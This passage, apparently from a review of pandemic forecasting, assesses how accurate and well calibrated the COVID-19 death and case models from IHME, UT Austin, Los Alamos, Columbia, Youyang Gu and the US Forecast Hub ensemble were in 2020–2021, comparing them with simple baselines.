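| Chin and colleagues | IHME, Youyang Gu, Texas, Los Alamos | Daily deaths in New York, and IHME's forecasts of intensive care beds | 25 March to 5 June |
| Pathak and Williams | IHME and Columbia | National daily deaths | Late March to about the end of May |
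| Pathak and Williams | Los Alamos and Texas | National daily deaths | Mid-April to early October |

The studies all found large errors. None compared the models with a simple baseline, so they can't show how much of the error was avoidable.

### IHME's next-day forecasts

Marchant and colleagues evaluated the IHME model's predictions without examining how it made them. They checked whether the Johns Hopkins count of a state's deaths on a particular day fell inside IHME's 95% prediction interval. If the intervals were well calibrated, the count would fall outside them in about 5% of states, or two or three.

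| Day | IHME version | States inside the interval | Fewer deaths than the interval | More deaths than the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 30 March | First curve fit | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| Tue 31 March | First curve fit | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| Wed 1 April | First curve fit | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| Thu 2 April | First curve fit | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| Sat 4 April | Revised curve fit | 74% | 24% | 2% |
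| Wed 8 April | Revised curve fit | 82% | 14% | 4% |
| Mon 13 April | Revised curve fit | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Fri 17 April | Revised curve fit | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tue 28 April | Revised curve fit | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Wed 29 April | Revised curve fit | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| Sat 2 May | Early-May revision | 45% | 47% | 8% |

Actual deaths fell outside the first IHME model's prediction intervals in 51% to 76% of states, at least ten times the expected rate. On Monday 30 March, most of the misses were in states with fewer deaths than forecast, but on Tuesday most were in states with more. Late weekend reports probably explain much of this reversal, which the model's bell curve could not account for because it had no term for the day of the week.

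IHME's intervals became less reliable as the forecast date approached. For 1 April, deaths in 43% of states fell inside the interval published three days earlier, compared with 37% for the interval from two days earlier and 24% for the one from the day before. This was probably because each new day of data narrowed the intervals without making the central forecasts much more accurate. Marchant and colleagues also found that, in the 25 states whose deaths on 31 March exceeded the interval, the errors in the forecasts from 29 March almost perfectly predicted the errors in those from 30 March (R² of 96%). They measured these errors in numbers of deaths, so a few badly hit states could account for most of that correlation. The model did consistently well in New York but less well in neighbouring New Jersey, although the two share a metropolitan area.

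### Why the first intervals were too narrow

The Texas team found a statistical mistake that helps explain these misses. IHME fitted its curve to cumulative deaths and calculated its intervals as if the error in each day's total were independent of the error in the previous day's. Woody, Tec and colleagues (2020), in *Projections for first-wave COVID-19 deaths across the US*, point out that this can't be true of running totals. If r is today's total and y is tomorrow's new deaths, tomorrow's total is r + y, and

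cov(r, r + y) = var(r) + cov(r, y)

The first term on the right is the variance of today's total, which is always positive. The two totals could be unrelated only if a high total today reliably led to fewer deaths tomorrow, by exactly enough to cancel that term. In practice, if an office misses five deaths on Monday, every later total is also five too low until someone adds the missing deaths. Twenty daily totals therefore contain much less information than twenty independent measurements, and a formula that treats them as independent gives intervals that are too narrow.

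Woody and colleagues fitted daily deaths instead. They used a negative binomial distribution, which allows for more variation in counts than chance alone would produce, and added a term for weekends. They kept IHME's bell-shaped curves but let each curve's height, timing and steepness change as phone data showed people staying at home. They also used only American data, because they doubted that Wuhan's experience could inform forecasts for American states.

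The team fitted its model to deaths up to 3 April and forecast the next 13 days in every state. The model's average error was 13.2 deaths a day, against 22.8 for IHME, and its 95% intervals contained 98.4% of the actual counts. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the team tested its own model from a single starting date and wrote up the test after the 13 days had passed. The comparison also used a version of the IHME model that IHME replaced on 5 April.

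The gap between the two models' forecasts was wider for dates further ahead. In UT Austin's *New Model Forecasts When States Likely to See Peak in COVID-19*, the Texas team forecast 75 deaths in Illinois on 30 April. IHME forecast two, which implied that the first wave there would be practically over by then. For Pennsylvania, the Texas team forecast 134 deaths that day and IHME forecast 35. Marchant and colleagues found that on 29 April even IHME's next-day forecasts were far too low for Pennsylvania and Ohio.

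### Wider intervals in April, narrower ones in May

IHME's coverage improved sharply in April, when IHME began basing its intervals on past errors. Marchant and colleagues traced the improvement to wider intervals. They divided the width of each state's interval at its forecast peak by the deaths forecast for that day, and this ratio rose sharply with the April releases. On 17 April, every state's death count fell inside its interval, which suggests that the intervals had become too wide. If states were independent, perfect 95% intervals would contain all 50 counts on fewer than one day in ten.

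On 5 April, IHME's uncertainty interval for the national total narrowed, while its intervals for daily deaths in individual states widened. A reader who followed only the national total would have thought IHME was becoming more certain.

The central forecasts did not improve. The median state's forecast was too low or about right in the first four days and too high on 4 and 13 April. From 17 April, when IHME switched to overlapping curves, it was too low for the rest of the month. Marchant and colleagues also compared percent errors across dates, using a transformation that limits the influence of extreme values. Next-day errors were larger on 4 and 13 April than with the first model, while four-day-ahead errors were about the same size across versions.

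The revision that Marchant and colleagues scored in early May was almost certainly the hybrid, which IHME published on 4 May with forecasts starting a couple of days earlier. Coverage fell again, to 45% on 2 May, 33% on 3 May, 23% on 4 May and 55% on 5 May. Most of the misses were states with fewer deaths than forecast, and they concluded that the new model systematically overestimated deaths. Four days are too few to show that, especially when they begin with a weekend. The share of states below the interval peaked at 71% on the Monday. On the Tuesday, coverage was still poor but there was little bias, with 25% of states below the interval and 20% above it.

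IHME had also started to smooth the death counts before fitting them. It replaced each cumulative total with the geometric mean of three days' totals and repeated the step ten times, so each value drew on up to ten days on either side. The resulting intervals described the trend in deaths, which varies less than the daily count. Marchant and colleagues objected that people allocating ventilators and beds need to know the daily risk in their own area. This objection is a good one when deaths really cluster on certain days, but it is weaker for reporting delays, since recording a death on Tuesday instead of Sunday doesn't change how many beds a hospital needed on Sunday.

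### Four models in New York

Chin and colleagues chose models that gave a daily death forecast with an interval. The forecasts started on 25 March for IHME, 2 April for Gu, 14 April for Texas and 16 April for Los Alamos. Only 10.2% of the forecasts were within 10% of the daily death count in the data each group used for its own model.

That test is harsh, especially on days with few deaths. On 10 April, New York reported 777 deaths. At that level, random variation would push the count more than 10% away from a perfect forecast on fewer than one day in a hundred, so chance explains almost none of the April errors. At 50 deaths a day, random variation would do so on more than four days in ten. Late reports added more noise to the counts.

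The groups also used different counts of past deaths. For New York, IHME used counts from the New York Times, while Gu and Los Alamos used daily reports from Johns Hopkins. Texas used the Times until 5 May and then a corrected Johns Hopkins series, which had a negative number of deaths on 19 April. The Times count jumped on 7 May, when the paper began including probable as well as confirmed deaths. This was in the first week of IHME's hybrid model, and almost any forecast would have been scored as a miss. Chin and colleagues therefore scored each model against its own source and then against all three. No model had the smallest errors throughout, whichever source they used.

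For IHME, they pooled forecasts from 1 to 14 days ahead and found the same sequence in the intervals as Marchant and colleagues had found across the states:

| IHME forecasts made | Model | Counts outside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | First curve fit | 45.7% |
| 3 April to 3 May | Revised curve fit | 26.0% |
| From 4 May | Hybrid | 47.4% |

Actual deaths fell outside the revised curve fit's intervals least often, but those intervals were roughly 300 to 2,000 deaths a day wide. For a state that had about 800 deaths a day at its worst, the wider intervals ruled out very few plausible death counts.

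The other three models differed most in how their intervals held up over time:

| Model | Misses 1 day ahead | Misses 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Gu, forecasts before 1 May | 44.8% | 48.3% |
| Gu, forecasts from 1 May | 28.6% | 13.6% |
| Texas | 14.6% | 67.5% |
| Los Alamos | 40.0% | 9.1% |

The Texas model did best for the next day and worst two weeks ahead, when its forecasts tended to be too low. Its coverage in New York was far below the 98.4% in the Texas team's own test, which used a similar horizon for all the states. New York may have been an unusually hard case, since deaths there stayed near their peak for longer than they would on a bell curve. The intervals may also have been slightly too narrow, because the Texas team published 90% intervals until 16 May and Chin and colleagues widened them to 95% with a standard formula.

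Los Alamos had the best coverage for forecasts five or more days ahead, but by the time its forecasts began, New York had been under lockdown for weeks and had made its main decisions about hospital capacity. Forecast errors generally shrank over time, but as Chin and colleagues point out, a government needs accurate forecasts most at the start of a wave. By 25 May, Governor Cuomo had given up on the modellers, saying they "were all wrong."

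Chin and colleagues recommended scoring models every day against measures chosen in advance, as in a clinical trial. They also recommended that a group that revises a failed model build a new record before officials rely on it. Under that rule, IHME would have had to start a new record when it introduced its hybrid model on 4 May, and when it revised its curve fit a month earlier.

### Intensive care beds

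Only IHME published early daily forecasts of the intensive care beds New York would need. Every forecast it made from 25 to 31 March for 1 April was too high, and the actual number fell outside all of their intervals, even though the intervals were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide. From the third week of April, the forecasts were too low. In late April, IHME forecast that New York would have no COVID-19 patients in intensive care by mid-May.

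IHME's March forecasts of bed use were probably too high because its early ratio of hospital admissions to deaths was too high. Its later forecasts were probably too low because the model calculated bed use from its death curve, which fell to zero too soon.

Chin and colleagues argue that inflated bed forecasts did harm. New York issued a directive on 25 March that led hospitals to discharge more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes, where over 5,800 people died. They say the state issued it because it expected to run out of beds. IHME's forecast can hardly have prompted the directive, because IHME published its first forecast a day later, on 26 March. Other projections may have contributed, since the ones Cuomo compared in April were all too high. The two totals alone are not enough to determine how many of the deaths resulted from the discharges.

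### IHME against Columbia

Pathak and Williams collected 22 IHME releases, dated 25 March to 23 May. They compared the national forecasts with a weekly moving average of Johns Hopkins death counts, which removes the weekend effect. Several releases covered each date, so they produced a single forecast per date in four ways: taking the earliest, taking the latest, averaging them equally, and averaging them with more weight on newer forecasts.

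IHME's forecasts were too low on average in all four versions, but the latest forecasts and the weighted average did much better than the earliest forecasts and the plain average. This is partly because the latest forecast for a date has the shortest horizon, and partly because the latest forecast for most days in May came from the hybrid, while the earliest came from the curve fit. Pathak and Williams noticed that the last five releases, which began around when IHME introduced the hybrid, had a much longer tail than the others. Their "IHME" error rates therefore mix the two models and probably understate how low the curve fit's forecasts were.

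Columbia's results depended even more on how Pathak and Williams combined its projections. Columbia published several scenarios at a time, and they focused on the one with contacts at 60% of normal because Google's mobility data suggested that it was closest to how Americans had behaved. A governor reading the projections in March did not have that information. The 60% series also included other scenarios. For March, it used one with 50% of normal contacts because Columbia had not published a 60% scenario. For May, after Columbia dropped the 60% scenario, it used the projection with the fewest deaths. In effect, the series followed Columbia's most optimistic scenario in each period.

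With that choice, Columbia had a smaller mean error than IHME but a larger mean absolute percent error. Both models' forecasts were too low on average. Columbia's forecasts from 31 March were far too high, even in the scenario with the deepest cuts in contact, so its later forecasts must have been low enough to outweigh these. The other scenarios did worse, and the one without any intervention did worst.

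Pathak and Williams wrote that IHME had outperformed Columbia under every contact assumption, as well as an average of the two groups' forecasts. They give Columbia more credit in their conclusion, where they also consider the signed errors and the shape of the curves. Unlike IHME's, Columbia's projections did not flatten towards zero at the end of the summer. Pathak and Williams argue that an accurate early forecast from IHME might have led the government to act sooner, for example on face coverings, which the CDC did not recommend for the general public until 3 April. IHME's forecasts had been public for little more than a week by then, so they can explain only a small part of that delay.

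### Los Alamos and Texas

Los Alamos and Texas began forecasting in mid-April, when more data were available and lockdowns were already in place, so Pathak and Williams did not compare them directly with IHME and Columbia. The Los Alamos and Texas national forecasts were too high on average, whereas IHME's and Columbia's were too low. Texas had a smaller mean percent error than Los Alamos but a larger mean absolute percent error.

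| Period in 2020 | Los Alamos, mean percent error |
|---|---|
| Mid-April to May | 39.3% |
| June and July | 14.2% |
| August to early October | 7.6% |

These errors are signed, so some of the fall could have come from high and low forecasts cancelling out. But the absolute errors fell too, so the forecasts did improve. Without a baseline, it is harder to say how much of the improvement was due to Los Alamos, because deaths changed more gradually in late summer than in April, which made them easier to forecast. The Texas errors fell in June and July and then rose again. As its errors rose, the Texas team paused publication for a time while it changed its method.

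The Texas model's forecasts were too low for New York two weeks ahead and too high for the country as a whole, so a model's bias in one state can be a poor guide to its bias elsewhere.

### Did SEIR models get the direction right?

Pathak and Williams suggest that SEIR models may have been better at predicting the epidemic's direction, and that curve fits may have been more accurate in the short term. Williams repeats the idea in *Early Forecasts of the COVID-19 Pandemic* and calls the evidence suggestive. The evidence is weaker than that, because the error measures behind it don't test either claim.

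Suppose deaths stay at 1,000 a day for four weeks. One forecaster predicts 700 every week. Another predicts 1,600, then 1,400, 600 and 400.

| Forecaster | Mean percent error | Mean absolute percent error |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 700 | −30% | 30% |
| Falling from 1,600 to 400 | 0% | 50% |

The second forecaster has a mean error of zero despite predicting a collapse that never happened, while the first got the direction right. Columbia's small mean error and large absolute error show only that its overshoots and undershoots roughly cancelled. Neither measure separates short horizons from long ones. Pathak and Williams used a better test, splitting the forecasts by horizon, and found that both groups' errors grew considerably beyond three or four weeks. This doesn't favour either kind of model.

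The comparison also depends on which models count as SEIR models, and the labels were less clear than they look:

| Model | Label in the conclusion of Pathak and Williams | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| IHME | Curve fit | Bell curves until 29 April, hybrid with a SEIR model from 4 May |
| Columbia | SEIR | SEIR model with scenarios |
| Los Alamos | Curve fit | Statistical growth model that allowed for the share of people still susceptible |
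| Texas | SEIR | Bell curves in April, later an average of bell curves and a SEIR model |

The Texas label matters most because the conclusion treats Texas as a second SEIR model that supports the result for Columbia. Woody and colleagues wrote in April that theirs was "not an epidemiological model" and that they did not try to model transmission. Sudhakar and colleagues call it an alternative curve-fitting method, though they also say that the underlying technology was compartmental. Williams's own entry lists the Texas model as a regression and describes regression as curve fitting. So in its first weeks, the comparison between Texas and Los Alamos was between two statistical models.

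Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2021) compared the forecasts that the CDC had collected over the first two waves with a simple time-series benchmark that used no epidemiology. No team beat the benchmark one week ahead, but some did three and four weeks ahead, mainly in the first wave. Any short-term advantage that curve fits had was therefore over other models, not over the benchmark.

There is better evidence for the narrower claim that bell curves failed after the peak. IHME's forecasts were too low from mid-April, and it expected almost no deaths in Illinois at the end of April. Two weeks ahead, the Texas model's prediction intervals missed two-thirds of New York's daily counts. The Texas team had anticipated part of this problem and did not use its first model to forecast more than two or three weeks ahead.

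Like IHME, the UT Austin team later added a SEIR model, because bell curves could describe a single peak but not several waves. UT Austin's *Mortality Modeling FAQ* explains how the team combined the two. For each state, it fitted both models without the latest week of data, checked how well each predicted that week, and then refitted them on all the data. The model that had predicted better got more weight in the forecast, so the balance between the two could differ between states and change with every release.

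## What the large comparisons of models found

Studies of the first wave compared at most four models over a few weeks. By summer 2020, many more groups were publishing dated forecasts, so researchers could score dozens of models against the same death counts. IHME had stopped using its bell curve by then, so almost all IHME results in the large comparisons are for its hybrid model. One early round of scoring, from July 2020, also covers the earlier curve-fit model.

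### Seven models worldwide

Friedman and colleagues scored seven models. They required each model to cover at least five countries, which excluded models of the United States alone, such as Columbia's.

| Group | Kind of model |
|---|---|
| IHME (hybrid) | Statistical trend in deaths, then a SEIR model |
| Youyang Gu | SEIR model with three reproduction numbers |
| DELPHI (MIT) | SEIR model with a response curve |
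| UCLA | SEIR model with unreported cases, fitted by machine learning |
| Imperial College London | SEIR model with age groups, driven by Google mobility data |
| University of Southern California (USC) | Epidemic model with infection rates that change over time |
| Los Alamos | Statistical growth model |

The main results are for forecasts from October 2020 and leave out Gu, who had stopped forecasting by the time the study appeared. Six weeks ahead, the median absolute percent error in total deaths was 6.9% for USC's model, 9.4% for IHME's hybrid, and under 15% for all the others. Across all the models, the median error grew from 1.0% at one week to 26.9% at twelve. USC (23.7%) and IHME (24.6%) still had the smallest errors at twelve weeks, and DELPHI had the largest (36.4%).

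These are medians over countries and US states, so half the errors were larger. In Eastern Europe and Central Asia, where deaths rose steeply that winter, the median error at six weeks was 29.8%. Among models from July, the largest errors were in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America.

The October forecasts from DELPHI, Los Alamos and UCLA were 9% to 10% too low at six weeks, while the others showed little bias. Friedman and colleagues think many models missed the winter wave because they had no seasonal term and so predicted that deaths would stay flat or fall. IHME's hybrid model had one, based on pneumonia deaths. The lack of a seasonal term is a reasonable explanation for the low forecasts, but a model could have a small error at six weeks without one. USC's model did best, and the study mentions seasonality only when describing IHME's.

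The researchers who ran this comparison were all on IHME's forecasting team. They published their code and data and reported that USC's model had outperformed their own, but they also chose which models qualified, which month to feature and which measure to emphasise. They called the results "surprisingly good" without comparing them to a simple baseline.

Reported US deaths rose from about 199,000 on 21 September 2020 to 240,000 on 11 November. A forecast made on 21 September that assumed no further deaths would have been only about 17% too low seven weeks later. An error of 7% to 15% at six weeks is better than that, but far less impressive than it sounds without this comparison.

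### Weekly deaths did not get easier to forecast

When IHME's team first scored the models, in July 2020, it calculated errors for both total and weekly deaths. These are the medians across all models, four weeks ahead:

| Month of forecast | Error in total deaths | Error in weekly deaths |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 25.1% | 65.1% |
| May 2020 | 13.6% | 62.5% |
| June 2020 | 10.2% | 67.0% |

Errors in forecasts of total deaths fell by more than half in two months, but forecasts of weekly deaths did not improve, and a typical forecast for a single week was still off by about two-thirds. The forecasts of total deaths improved largely because each month more deaths had already happened when the forecasts were made. The team that compared the models reached much the same conclusion and noted that weekly deaths are harder to predict.

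In the same early scoring, SEIR models performed very differently from one another. Imperial's April forecasts, six weeks ahead, had a median error of +2,165%, or more than 20 times the actual deaths. For models from June, Imperial's forecasts at that horizon were still 227% too high, while Gu's were unbiased and IHME's hybrid was 0.3% too low. Friedman and colleagues attribute overshooting to how fast simulated infections can double, but Gu's results show that a SEIR model can avoid it.

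### What the July scoring found about the curve fit

The July 2020 study scored IHME's curve fit separately from the two versions of the hybrid. It measured how many days each model's predicted peak in daily deaths was from the actual peak. The table gives the median error for forecasts from April.

| Model | Two weeks before the peak | Six weeks before the peak |
|---|---|---|
| IHME curve fit | 10 | 23 |
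| DELPHI | 9 | 28 |
| Los Alamos | 16 | 30 |
| Youyang Gu | 13 | 36 |

The IHME curve fit predicted the timing of the peak most accurately six weeks ahead, and two weeks ahead its error was one day larger than DELPHI's. This was an advantage for hospitals that needed to know when demand would be highest, but an error of 23 days is large when the peak is six weeks away. Most models predicted the peak too early. April forecasts made six weeks ahead were early by a median of 28 days, so a typical forecaster expected the peak in two or three weeks when it was more than six weeks away.

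The test probably also made the curve fit look more accurate than it was. It could include only places where deaths had peaked by July, so a model that had predicted an early peak was not penalized for places where deaths were still rising. IHME's model assumed that every state would peak a few weeks after closing down.

IHME's curve fit did less well at forecasting the number of deaths. For total deaths six weeks ahead, the three best models from April were Los Alamos (26.5% error), Gu (26.7%) and DELPHI (29.3%). A bell curve can get the timing of the peak about right and still forecast far too few deaths after it, as IHME's did in many states.

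IHME's first hybrid had the smallest error among May models at six weeks, 11.6% against Gu's 13.1%. Among June models, IHME's second hybrid and Gu were practically tied at four weeks (6.4% and 6.5%). When the team later rescored the June models, Gu had the smaller error at six weeks (9.9% against 13.4%) and IHME had the smaller error at ten (20.3% against 22.1%). These differences are too small and inconsistent to establish that either model was better.

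Predictions of when the peak would come improved little over the rest of the year. In the published study, the models' median error was 8 days for forecasts made one week ahead, 20 days at six weeks and 29 days at eight. The median error fell from 19 days for a place's first peak to 16 for later ones, and the forecasts were still about a week too early.

### The Forecast Hub's ensemble

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub allowed a much larger comparison. Cramer and colleagues report that it had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022. The Hub covered only the United States, but it included many modeling groups that Friedman and colleagues had to leave out.

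Each week the Hub's staff combined the eligible forecasts into one, called an ensemble, and from 27 April 2020 the CDC published it. At first they averaged the forecasts, giving each model the same weight. In late July they switched to the median, which is less affected by extreme forecasts. If five models forecast 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 9,000 deaths, the average is 2,640 and the median is 1,100.

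The Hub's organisers checked 2,512 of the ensemble's early forecasts, made between 27 April and 20 July 2020, against total deaths. The 95% intervals contained 92% to 96% of the outcomes, depending on the horizon, after the organisers rounded the ends of each interval outwards to whole numbers. Without rounding, coverage was 87% to 90%, mainly because some intervals for small places started just above zero new deaths and those places had none that week. The rounding is fair because a count of deaths can't be a fraction.

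The ensemble's central forecasts for the whole country were off by an average of 760 deaths one week ahead and about 2,400 four weeks ahead. The United States was recording roughly 5,600 deaths a week, so the four-week error was about a tenth of the new deaths in that period. The ensemble was much better calibrated than IHME's early forecasts, whose intervals had missed most states' next-day counts. But the ensemble had an easier task, because it began after the first peak and predicted total deaths rather than daily counts.

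### How many models beat the baseline

The Hub's researchers compared forecasts of weekly deaths with its "same as last week" baseline over two overlapping periods. The first was entirely in 2020, and the second, covered in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, continued to October 2021. They used the weighted interval score, where lower is better.

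| | Mid-May to mid-December 2020 | Late April 2020 to October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Models scored, besides the baseline | 22 | 27 |
| Better than the baseline overall | 11 | 18 |
| Better one week ahead | 8 | 11 |
| Better four weeks ahead | 13 | 19 |
| Ensemble's score (baseline = 1) | 0.63 | 0.61 |

In 2020, half of the models were no more accurate than a baseline forecast that deaths would stay at their current level. More models were better than the baseline four weeks ahead than one week ahead, because the baseline gets less accurate with every week that deaths rise or fall.

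The share of models that beat the baseline rose to two-thirds when the researchers added 2021, but modellers had not necessarily improved. The longer period included the whole winter wave, when the baseline, a forecast of no change, did badly. Its average error four weeks ahead was 56.8 in the first period and 70.1 in the second. The two evaluations also covered different models, because some teams had stopped forecasting and others had joined.

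The ensemble had the best score in both periods. It was rarely the most accurate model for a given state and week, but it was the only one that ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. Over the longer period, it was the only model that beat the baseline in every state. Its 95% intervals contained the observed value 90% of the time. Among the individual models, only the University of Massachusetts model (93%) and a joint model from the University of California San Diego and Northeastern University (91%) came within five percentage points of 95%.

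The ensemble was weakest when deaths changed direction. In general, the models forecast too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. Because most of them shared this error, combining them could not remove it. The ensemble's worst week in the evaluation for forecasts four weeks ahead was in early December 2020, when 15 of 26 other models beat it. During North Dakota's wave in late 2020, its 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the outcomes.

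Some teams also sent the Hub forecasts for up to 20 weeks ahead, closer to the horizon of IHME's first release. In the 2020 scoring, average errors at 20 weeks were five to six times those at one week. From eight weeks onwards, the 95% intervals were much too narrow. They contained fewer than half of the outcomes on average, and the figure for individual models ranged from 5% to 80%.

### Where IHME's hybrid ranked

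IHME's hybrid was one of ten individual models that beat the baseline in 2020. Over the longer period, it scored 0.79, meaning its error was 21% lower than the baseline's. It ranked 12th of 28 models, ahead of Los Alamos (0.85), Columbia (0.92) and DELPHI (0.99).

The intervals from IHME's hybrid model were much worse than its central forecasts. Only 59% of outcomes fell inside its 95% intervals and 25% inside its 50% intervals. The baseline's 95% intervals contained 88% of outcomes, and only five of the 28 models had lower coverage than the hybrid at that level. IHME had replaced its method twice since March 2020, but its published intervals were still too narrow.

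The coverage figures run to October 2021, so IHME's coverage in 2020 alone could have been better or worse. The evaluation also had conflicts of interest, because the Hub's staff were scoring an ensemble they had built, and Gu, Murray and members of most of the other teams co-wrote the paper. However, the forecasts were public and time-stamped, so anyone could repeat the scoring.

### Youyang Gu's own rankings

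Gu's web page *Historical Performance* (2020) ranks the Hub's models each week on their forecasts of total deaths, for dates from 2 May to 3 October. He thought four weeks was the best horizon for comparing models, since it is too long for a trivial method to work well and too short to need many assumptions about the future. He trusted the state comparisons more than the national ones because each week provides 51 state results and only one national result.

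His baseline, which repeated the previous week's average deaths, beat many of the models at short horizons. The top three models in each week's state rankings nearly always came from the same five: his own, UCLA, Los Alamos, the University of Massachusetts and the Hub's ensemble.

Gu had a stake in the result, but the Hub's scoring of 2020 forecasts supports his claim about his own model. It was among the five best individual models even though it used only data on deaths. Only three of the ten individual models that beat the baseline used data other than case and death counts.

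UCLA's place among the leaders is harder to confirm. In the Hub's longer evaluation, UCLA's model scored 1.37, well behind the baseline, and its 95% intervals contained the observed value only 31% of the time. Its central forecasts were also less accurate than the baseline's, so narrow intervals only partly explain the poor score. The model may have done worse after Gu's rankings ended, or been better at forecasting total deaths than weekly deaths.

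### Forecasts of cases

Cases are harder to forecast than deaths because a rise in deaths usually follows a rise in reported cases, while cases have few early indicators of their own. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) compared 51 models whose forecasts of American cases were submitted to the Hub between July 2020 and January 2022. It compared their mean absolute percent error four weeks ahead with that of two baselines, one that assumed cases would stay at their latest level and one that extended the trend of the previous two weeks. About two-thirds of the models failed to beat the first baseline, and about a third failed to beat the second.

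Chharia and colleagues also sorted the models by type and concluded that no type was consistently better than the others. In July and August 2020, only four models beat both baselines. Three were SEIR models or close relatives, and the fourth mixed SEIR equations with machine learning. Mixed models had the lowest average error in those two months, and ensembles had the highest. From September 2020 to mid-February 2021, ensembles did best and mixed models worst. In the last period, from July 2021, ensembles did best again and SEIR models worst.

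That conclusion seems right, though the averages behind it are easily skewed. In the spring of 2021, the mixed models had an average error of 1,421%, yet four of them beat both baselines, so a few extreme forecasts must have produced most of that average. The models also did not all forecast the same weeks. The researchers acknowledge that the best score over the whole study, an error of 5%, came from a model that covered a short period with no turning points.

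In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020-2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable result from the same archive. Most of the 24 teams they scored beat a simple baseline, and ensembles did best. They scored prediction intervals as well as central forecasts and adjusted for missing weeks, while Chharia and colleagues did neither. These differences probably explain much of the disagreement, and the adjustment for missing weeks makes the comparison by Lopez and colleagues fairer.

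Neither study showed that the models could reliably forecast the start of a wave. Lopez and colleagues found that while cases were growing in the winter of 2020, the 95% intervals for cases contained fewer than half of the outcomes. In November 2020, this was true even of the ensemble's forecasts for the following week. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021, after similar failures in later waves.

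### Nine models in eight states

*Assessing the Performance of COVID-19 Forecasting Models in the U.S* (Colonna and Evans, 2020) compared forecasts of weekly deaths from nine Hub models with the outcomes in Idaho, Louisiana, Maine and New York. Each model made forecasts on 13 June and 11 July 2020 for one week and four weeks ahead, giving 16 comparisons across the four states.

For each forecast, they divided the actual deaths by the predicted deaths, and they took the geometric mean of the results. A mean of 2 means twice as many people died as the model had forecast. They also calculated the spread, the factor by which a model's individual results typically varied around that mean. The last column of the table gives the scores from the Hub's evaluation to October 2021 for the models it included.

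| Model | Actual deaths ÷ forecast | Spread | Hub score (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Wyman | 1.01 | 1.57 | 0.72 |
| Covid19Sim | 1.09 | 1.47 | 1.02 |
| University of Massachusetts | 1.11 | 1.71 | 0.63 |
| US Army engineers | 1.15 | 2.88 | not scored |
| Texas | 1.33 | 3.88 | not scored |
| Youyang Gu | 1.35 | 1.70 | not scored |
| UCLA | 1.78 | 2.04 | 1.37 |
| Northeastern | 2.36 | 2.31 | 0.77 |
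| Johns Hopkins | 0.61 | 1.75 | 0.99 |

The researchers describe all nine models as variants of the SEIR model, although the Texas model began as a set of bell curves. Even so, their death forecasts ranged from more than 60% too high (Johns Hopkins) to less than half the actual number (Northeastern).

Sixteen comparisons are too few to rank the models. The Texas model forecast no deaths in Idaho for one week, and Colonna and Evans replaced this with 0.1 to avoid dividing by zero. Without that forecast, the model's ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.00 and its spread from 3.88 to 2.19. The Northeastern model looks the most biased in this test but did well in the Hub's evaluation, which used thousands of its forecasts.

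The test is more useful for showing that a model can have good central forecasts but poor intervals. Covid19Sim had the smallest spread and little bias, but outcomes fell outside its intervals more often than chance could plausibly explain. Only the intervals from Oliver Wyman, the University of Massachusetts and Gu were clearly consistent with the outcomes. Covid19Sim's 95% intervals also did poorly in the Hub's evaluation, where they contained only 34% of outcomes.

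The researchers later repeated the test with forecasts from January and February 2021 in Georgia, Maryland, Vermont and Wyoming, when six of the nine models were still running. In summer, eight of the nine had forecast too few deaths, while in winter five of the six forecast too many. Deaths were generally rising in the summer test and falling in the winter one, so the most likely explanation is that the models reacted slowly when the trend changed. A model's bias in one season therefore did not reliably predict its bias in the next. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) scored 22 models in 49 states, but only for 2021, so it doesn't show how the models ranked in 2020.

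### Differences within and between the families

In the Hub's longer evaluation, SEIR models' scores ranged from 0.63 for the University of Massachusetts to 1.51 for the company Predictive Science, with IHME's hybrid in between. Statistical models from Georgia Tech (0.75), Carnegie Mellon (0.78) and Los Alamos (0.85) fell within that range, so a governor could infer very little about a model's accuracy by knowing it was a SEIR model.

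In *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, Taylor and Taylor (2022) made one combined forecast from the Hub's SEIR-type models, another from all its other models, and a third from both groups, and scored each on weekly deaths. The table compares each combination with the average of all the models.

| Models combined | Using the average | Using the median |
|---|---|---|
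| SEIR-type only | 5.1% better | 4.2% better |
| Others only | 8.0% worse | 3.7% better |
| All | (the benchmark) | 6.6% better |

The average of the SEIR-type models' forecasts was clearly more accurate than the average of the other models' forecasts. This advantage almost disappeared with medians, which extreme forecasts barely affect. The most likely reason is that the other models produced more extreme forecasts, while their typical forecasts were about as good. The median of all the models' forecasts was more accurate than the median of either group, which suggests that the two groups made somewhat different errors. In forecasts for the country as a whole, the SEIR-type models' average was 15.7% worse than the benchmark, while the other models' average was 3.2% worse.

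About three-quarters of the weeks in this test fell after 2020, so it is weaker evidence about that year. The category of other models also combined neural networks, time-series models and curve fits with agent-based models, which simulate transmission as SEIR models do. These evaluations did not test SEIR models against IHME's original bell curve, which IHME had abandoned before the evaluations began scoring weekly deaths. The only large comparison of the two is the July 2020 scoring, in which the curve fit was good at dating peaks but did not rank in the top three for total deaths.

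Taylor and Taylor also tried following the single model with the best record so far in each state, as an official might have done. This scored about 20% worse than the plain average of all the models.

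## How to judge a forecast whose policy assumptions failed

IHME's April forecast of about 60,000 American deaths assumed that every state would impose strict distancing and keep it until the end of May, but much of the country never did. Imperial College London's best-known projection, of 2.2 million American deaths, assumed that nobody would act to slow the spread. The death toll matched neither number, but that does not obviously count against either model.

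### Forecasts and conditional projections

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, while a conditional projection is a statement of what would happen if some assumption held, whether or not anyone expects it to. *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (Schroeder 2021) gives the example of a hurricane that will probably stay at sea. A meteorologist can still say that it would weaken if it reached land, and that statement isn't wrong if the storm stays at sea.

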